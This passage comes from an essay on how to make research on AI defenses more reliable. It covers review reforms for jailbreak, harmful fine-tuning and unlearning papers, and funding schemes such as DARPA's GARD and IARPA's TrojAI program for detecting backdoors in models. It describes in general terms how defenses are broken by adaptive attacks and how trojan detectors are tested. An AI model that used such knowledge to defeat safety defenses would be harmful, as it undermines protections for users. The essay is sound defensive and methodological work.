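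This rule removes much of the reason to exaggerate. A paper on a defense that works only against weak attacks can be accepted if it claims only that. TMLR published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023, according to *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). In 2026, 64 of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for presentation came from TMLR, so authors can publish there and still get a conference audience. The journal's growth shows that authors like the model, but it doesn't show that the papers are more reliable. A better test would be to retest similar numbers of TMLR and conference papers and compare how many claims hold up.

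Checklists are a lighter remedy. NeurIPS requires authors to complete one on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. In the April version of its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is usually no reason to reject a paper and that authors deserve credit for being open about limitations. Joelle Pineau and others reported that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The conference introduced both a checklist and a policy encouraging code release in 2019, so the checklist's separate effect is unknown. Released code can also be incomplete, as it usually was in Iversen and colleagues' audit.

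Registered reports go further by moving the main review before the experiment. Reviewers judge the question and the planned method, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan. In psychology, Anne Scheel and others (2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that ordinary papers probably report failures less often than they occur.

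Workshops at NeurIPS tried a version of preregistration in 2020 and 2021. The format would suit a comparison of ten unlearning methods, where the authors can fix the models, the settings to search and the scoring rule in advance. It suits adaptive attacks less well, because a good attacker changes the plan after each failure, as Carlini and Wagner did with the toughest of the ten image detectors they attacked. Authors could instead register the threat model, the attacker's minimum budget and the measure of success, without committing to a particular attack.

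### A track for refutations

Better reviewing will still miss errors, and conferences have few ways to correct them afterward. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate track for papers that challenge published work. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive, and about a central claim of an influential paper. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, whose authors could respond during review.

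The track would cover more than failed replications, since a result can be reproducible and the conclusion still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a new optimizer that seemed to beat a standard one because the new optimizer's developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who noticed this described it only on Twitter and said the field would not value a paper about it. Another example is InstaHide, a privacy method. Nicholas Carlini complained that its developers never defined privacy, so nobody could write a paper that broke it.

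Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience. They also discuss the risk that refutations will be wrong. Critics of one defense for image classifiers first claimed that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. A bad attack paper can discredit a useful defense, so reviewers should check critiques as strictly as they check the papers being criticized.

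NeurIPS did not create this track for 2026, but it opened or widened three routes that cover part of the same ground.

| Route at NeurIPS 2026 | What it accepts | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Negative Results" papers in the main track | Failures that the authors explain through deeper analysis | The result must be surprising and change how people approach an important question |
| Evaluations & Datasets track | Audits, reproductions and stress tests of evaluations, including negative results | The contribution has to be about evaluation |
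| Reproducibility track | Confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce | TMLR must accept the paper first, and the original work must date from 2025 or later |

The first route is narrower than its name suggests. NeurIPS (2026) gives as model examples a proof that several definitions of fairness conflict and a study that overturned common beliefs about why neural networks generalize. After Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, the failure of a thirteenth would surprise few reviewers, though a company about to install that defense would want to know about it.

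The second route is more promising for the problems in these three fields. Under NeurIPS's call for evaluation papers, submissions need not introduce a model or outperform earlier work, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings. A study showing that a popular jailbreak benchmark ranks defenses wrongly would fit well. The reproducibility track is better suited to a retest of one method, but its date limit excludes RMU and many other older methods that researchers still use as baselines. Its papers also do not appear in the proceedings, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The conference opens on December 6, 2026, so it is too early to know whether any of this will change what researchers work on.

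### A short review form

General guidelines are too broad to specify what a defense paper should show. The form below is a proposal based on the four signals. It also uses TMLR's rule that authors may close a gap between their claims and their evidence by claiming less.

| Signal | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Largest claim without that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive evaluation | How hard did someone who knew the method try to defeat it? | A stated threat model and attacks that pass the usual checks; for unlearning, relearning tests with a model that never had the knowledge | "It stops these particular attacks", or "the model no longer shows the knowledge on these questions" |
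| Replication | Would the gain appear again? | Several training runs, intervals for the differences, a second model, and some answers checked by hand | "We saw this gain in one run on one model" |
| Ablations with strong baselines | Does the new part beat something simpler that had the same tuning and data? | Results for each part alone and for the method without it, with equal tuning for the baselines | "The whole package had this effect", with no credit to the new part and no claim to beat other methods |
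| Mechanistic understanding | What did the explanation predict before the test? | A prediction that could have failed, ideally checked on another model | "It works in these tests, and we don't know why" |

The last row should count least toward a decision, since adversarial training held up without a full explanation and Circuit Breakers failed despite having one.

Here is an invented abstract for a defense called KEEL:

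> Fine-tuning strips open-weight models of their safety training. KEEL removes hazardous knowledge with a new loss that controls the model's gradients. It cuts the attack success rate from 62% to 9%, beats six earlier defenses and makes open release safe.

Suppose the rest of the paper gives these details. The authors trained one defended model and attacked it once, for 1,000 steps at one learning rate. They scored it on 100 prompts. The best earlier defense, at its default settings, had an attack success rate of 14%. KEEL's training also included 5,000 refusal examples that the other defenses did not get.

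The attack is the biggest gap, because a real attacker would try other learning rates. The claim that open release is safe has to go. The fall from 62% to 9% is far too large to blame on the choice of prompts, but another training run could give a different figure. KEEL's lead over the best earlier defense is five answers in 100, which could easily be chance, and the extra examples or the rival's default settings could also explain it. Nothing in the paper tests whether the knowledge is gone, so "removes" has to go too. What remains is a smaller abstract:

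> We trained one open-weight model with a new loss and 5,000 extra refusal examples. After 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning at one learning rate, attacks succeeded on 9% of 100 prompts, compared with 62% without the defense. We have not tested other attack settings or separated the effects of the loss and the examples.

This version is accurate but may not interest many readers yet. A good reviewer would name the one or two experiments that would help most, which here are running the same attack at several learning rates and training a model on the refusal examples without the new loss. Both would take little work compared with what the authors have already done, and either could end the project or make it much more convincing.

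### Would a strict bar end work on defenses?

Some researchers will worry that such a form leaves reviewers nothing to accept. An attack paper needs only one success, while a defense paper has to argue that many attacks fail. If reviewers had accepted only defenses that adaptive attackers beat less than 10% of the time, they would have rejected all twelve in Nasr and colleagues' retest. They would also have rejected the field's best example of lasting progress, Madry's adversarial training, which attackers still beat more than half the time on color photographs. Under that rule, sensible students would switch to writing attacks.

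The form sets a different standard, which a modest claim can meet if it holds up. Adversarial training deserved to pass because its claimed accuracy, though low, held up when others attacked it. A paper on Booster could make a similarly modest claim, that with tuned settings Booster protected one of Hossain and colleagues' models well against a weak attack but not against a full one. From that, a company that runs a fine-tuning service could learn where the defense might be useful.

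Reviewers can apply the same questions to attacks. A new jailbreak should work better than simply repeating the plain request for the same number of attempts. Some well-known jailbreaks failed to do this in Luo and Han's comparison. An attack adds little if it targets a defense that nobody uses and others have already broken. If attack papers also have to support their claims, researchers have less incentive to switch from defenses to attacks.

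Competition at conferences is a harder problem. When only about a quarter of papers get in, an honest author with a modest abstract loses out to authors who make bold claims if other reviewers don't check those claims. TMLR avoids this because, as *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* notes, it has no acceptance quota. At a conference, area chairs would have to apply the form to every paper on the subject to avoid penalizing the authors who followed it.

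### The cost in time and computing

Reviewers' time is the smaller burden if the form is used only in these fields. If a conference receives 300 papers on defenses and unlearning, and each paper's three reviewers spend two extra hours apiece, the total is 1,800 hours. The same effort for all 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 129,000 hours, or some 65 years of full-time work.

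Authors would pay for most of the computing. Comparing a new fine-tuning defense with four baselines takes five runs if each model is attacked once. Repeating each attack with three learning rates and five random seeds takes 75 runs, not counting those needed to tune the baselines. A company can afford that more easily than a graduate student can. Reviewers can help by accepting narrower claims, so that a student can test one small model thoroughly and say that the results cover only that model. They can also ask for the least expensive decisive experiment first and drop their other requests if the defense fails it. AI agents could do some of the reruns, though a person still has to work out why a rerun failed.

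Nobody knows whether the form would improve decisions, but a conference could test this. NeurIPS's program chairs already run randomized experiments on the review process. They could give the form to the reviewers of a random half of the defense papers, and later have an independent team attack the defenses in a sample of accepted papers from each half. The form would be worth using if more claims held up in the half reviewed with it and the number of defenses accepted didn't fall sharply.

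## What could funders pay for?

Reviewers can only judge work that authors have already chosen to do. A funder can pay for work that brings authors little credit, such as spending six months attacking someone else's defense or maintaining a shared set of test models. A funder can also make later payments depend on a test run by someone other than the grantee. Two US government programs have tried parts of this since 2019.

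### GARD kept defenders and testers apart

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the US military. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described a 48-month program on defenses against inputs designed to fool machine learning systems. Organizations funded to build defenses could not also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed and ran the test scenarios.

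DARPA compared four accuracies. Let N be a model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The two main scores were

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P) and gain over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

For images, the recovery target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 and then 0.95, and the target for gain over baseline rose from 1.3 to 2 and then 3. DARPA suggested Madry's adversarial training as a baseline, one so strong that a gain of 3 may have been impossible. Suppose an undefended classifier is right 95% of the time without an attack and never under attack, while the baseline is right 47% of the time under attack, as Madry's classifier was on color photographs. A perfect defense would then have a gain of 95/47, or about 2. A gain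 of 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, so a funder should measure the baseline before setting a target.

DARPA also limited GARD to published attacks. The testbed's builders were to adapt these attacks to each scenario, but the call does not mention adapting them to each defense. A defense could therefore have met GARD's targets and still failed against a tailored attack like those of Tramèr and colleagues.

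According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. A DARPA official called the resulting defenses state of the art. The agency's own summary, DARPA's *GARD*, gives no scores against the targets but lists four public resources:

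- Armory, a testbed for repeatable evaluations of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defenses that existed before GARD and that the program expanded
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing attacks that use printed patches to fool object detectors
- a set of "test dummies" from Google, which are defenses already known to be broken

DARPA (2021) presented the dummies as practice for researchers learning to evaluate defenses. They also help check whether an attack is strong enough. Armory's developers have since released a general-purpose version, *Armory-library*. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said on the Open Source Initiative's podcast (*Episode 6*) that he did not expect any one defense to stay perfect forever. He hoped that shared tools would help new defenses spread quickly after each new attack, and on that view the tools matter more than any defense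 the program funded.

### TrojAI tested entries on hidden models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a similar agency for the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI program in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a sticker in a photograph. Research teams built software to detect trojans and, later, to remove them. Like researchers who study jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and unlearning, those who study trojans compete on shared benchmarks.

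*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testing worked. Each team developed a detector on public models and sent the complete program to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute ran it, without internet access, on models the team had never seen. The best entries were then run on a second hidden set, the holdout set, which could reveal whether teams had fitted their detectors to the first set by entering repeatedly. The testers built 19,264 models in all, about half of them with trojans.

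In the first round, a detector had to get its error score below about 0.345. Always answering "50% likely" would score 0.69. Four teams had entries that met the target on the first hidden set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* shows that two of them met it again on the holdout set, while the other two scored 0.40 and 0.41. Those misses were within the margin of error.

The fourth round shows the value of hidden models more clearly. One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth entry did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. Without the hidden models, the three failed entries would have looked like the team's best. Reese and colleagues found no sign in that round that teams had fitted their detectors to the first hidden set.

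But the detectors were often too specialized. The testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's third-round detector did well in its own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round.

In a later round, which used language models, four teams' detectors told trojaned models from clean ones perfectly on a set of 12 models, in which every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When the testers then tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. A similar change in an earlier round had made little difference. The extra models cost almost nothing because the testers had already trained them and left them out of the official set for missing its requirements.

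The scoring rule also affected what teams built. The first rule punished confident mistakes heavily, which encouraged detectors to give answers close to 50%. The program later switched to a measure of how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. For methods that remove trojans, it used

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy afterward / accuracy before)

If a method cuts an attack's success rate by 90% (from 90% to 9%) and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy (72% out of 80%), its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A method that destroys nearly all of the model's accuracy scores close to zero, however well it stops the attack.

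Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan with certainty, and that the usual detection methods do not work on today's largest language models. IARPA's program left behind public datasets of models and open-source testing software, although fewer outside researchers took part than the agency had hoped. The program's manager told AFCEA that it had produced a bit more than 150 publications, but publication counts are a poor measure of lasting progress because churn produces papers too. The models are more likely to last, because researchers can use them to test future detectors.

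### Contests and bounties

In a contest, the funder pays for results, so people without a grant or a university post can take part. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which the entrants, taken together, broke defenses in scenarios where automated search failed.

CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) offered $50,000. In one track, entrants built trojans that were as hard to detect as possible, and the organizers ran several detectors on them. The organizers then used the winning method to make the models for a final round, in which other entrants tried to detect the trojans. The defenders therefore faced a new attack designed to beat existing detectors. The practice leaderboard did not count toward the final ranking, so entrants had less to gain from fitting their entries to it.

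The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) rewarded methods for removing backdoors and, like TrojAI, combined protection and usefulness in one score. The winner averaged 91 out of 100 across six tasks, but its lowest score was 76, and the runner-up's lowest score, 68, was on the same task. A prize for the best average gives entrants little reason to find out why one task is harder, though the answer might be more useful to later researchers than the ranking.

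A bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who breaks a particular system. It suits commercial products because it gives attackers a reason to report a weakness instead of selling or publishing it. But an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of security unless the sponsor reports how many people tried and for how long. Skilled attackers may not try if the prize is small or the rules are narrow.

### What a current funder asks for

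The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests commercial models, also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

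In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI lists five criteria for the first stage. A proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be likely to deliver. To count as innovative, a proposal should "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". The guidance does not mention replication, independent testing or shared tools. Researchers who wanted to retest six unlearning methods could argue that they were filling a gap in knowledge, which the guidance welcomes, but would struggle to show originality. At the second stage, each funder in the coalition may apply its own criteria, so some may value such work more than the guidance suggests.

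AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. At the end, its staff review a final report to see whether the grantees achieved the agreed outcomes. This protects AISI against paying for work that nobody did, but it does not test whether a defense withstands attacks. AISI could keep this system and have another team attack the defense before the last payment.

The project concerns AI systems that act against people's intentions, so it only partly overlaps with research on misuse, which AISI's separate Challenge Fund covers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a budget of £5 million and grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects.

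### Five ways to pay for testing

| What the funder pays for | What it rewards | How people could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication grants | Careful repetition, whatever the result | Choosing easy papers, or famous ones that look likely to fail |
| A standing test team | Skill at attacking many defenses over several years | Tuning a defense to the team's usual attacks |
| Shared model checkpoints | Saved models that other researchers can test | Releasing only models on which the developer's own method looks good |
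| Prizes for breaking a defense | Successful attacks, from anyone | Exploiting mistakes by the judge, or holding an attack back until the prize grows |
| Milestone payments | Reaching an agreed target | Negotiating an easy target or a weak test |

A funder can prevent the first kind of gaming by choosing the papers itself, for example by drawing at random from those that other researchers use most. It should also pay for tests under slightly changed conditions, which is how Qi and colleagues found RepNoise's weakness.

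Funders could pay for a standing team to test published AI defenses. The team would keep its tools and experience from one test to the next, and the field would depend less on a few skilled attackers who choose their own targets. In cybersecurity, the organization MITRE runs repeated rounds of independent evaluations with participating companies, based on how real attackers behave. Funders should pay the team directly, because testers who rely on developers for their income have a reason to test less rigorously.

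Shared checkpoints save other researchers the cost of training. Song and colleagues' audit relied on models that were already public, and *OpenUnlearning* released its checkpoints too. Shared models should include failures as well as successes, since TrojAI's rejected models proved useful for a test nobody had planned.

Milestone payments need the most care. If researchers get paid only when their defense succeeds, they have a reason to test it against weak attacks. It would be better to pay them when an independent test confirms what they claimed, even if they claimed only that the defense slows an attacker down. The funder would have to reject claims too vague to be proven wrong, such as "it helps against some attacks".

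### How to split £2 million

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a funder has £2 million for new defenses. Developing one costs £100,000, and having another team test it costs £25,000. One new defense in ten works, but the developers report success for all of them. The independent test passes 90% of the defenses that work and 10% of those that don't.

If the funder spends everything on development, it gets 20 defenses, of which two work on average, and nobody knows which two. If it pays for a test of each one, it can afford 16:

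16 × (£100,000 + £25,000) = £2 million

On average, 1.6 of the 16 defenses work, and 1.44 of those pass. Another 1.44 pass but don't work. A defense that passes therefore has a 50% chance of working.

The funder could also develop 15 defenses, test each once, and pay a second team to test those that pass. This costs about £1.94 million on average.

| Plan | Defenses developed | Working defenses among them | Defenses left to choose from | Chance that one of these works |
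| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No independent tests | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 10% |
| One test each | 16 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 50% |
| A second test for those that pass | 15 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 90% |

The third plan loses an average of 0.5 more working defenses than the first before testing, and the tests wrongly reject another 0.3. But a company that installs one of the remaining defenses has a 90% chance of choosing one that works, compared with 10% under the first plan.

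The result depends most on the quality of the test. If a static evaluation passed 90% of bad defenses and 90% of good ones, a defense that passed would still have only a 10% chance of working, and the £400,000 spent on testing 16 defenses would be wasted. The second test also has to use different attacks, or it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If only one new defense in fifty works, which may be closer to the truth in some of these fields, the chance that a defense works after passing two good tests falls from 90% to about 62%.

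In the example, every defense either works or is useless. In practice, a failed defense might contain an idea that a later one needs, which is a reason to develop more defenses. But developers who expect an independent test may put more effort into finding weaknesses themselves.

### Room for early ideas to fail

Strict tests can also end a good line of research too soon. Madry's adversarial training is one of the few image defenses that lasted, but under the same assumptions as before, its recovery score would have been 47/95, or about 0.49. That is enough for GARD's first phase but well short of the 0.7 required in the second. DARPA did plan to consider other measures, such as the computing power required, before judging whether a team had met its goals.

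Research on science funding supports giving researchers time. In 2011, the economist Pierre Azoulay and others compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute tolerates early failure and gives researchers a lot of freedom, while the government grants had shorter review cycles. The Howard Hughes group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. The institute picks exceptional people, so selection could explain part of the difference despite the matching. Citations also don't show whether a security method survives an attack.

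A funder could give small first grants with no outside test and require one only before a larger second grant. Researchers whose defense fails the test could still get the second grant if they can explain the failure and what they would try next. This would leave room for unusual ideas without letting a defense attract more money every year based only on its developers' own tests.

Funded tests can also produce new churn. If payments always depend on the same hidden models, teams will learn what those models have in common. Even though TrojAI changed its tests between rounds, some detectors worked well in one round and badly in the next. Testers can limit this by choosing some attacks after developers have submitted their defense, and by adding the best new attacks each year. They should also keep some old tests, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a worse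 defense or a harder test.
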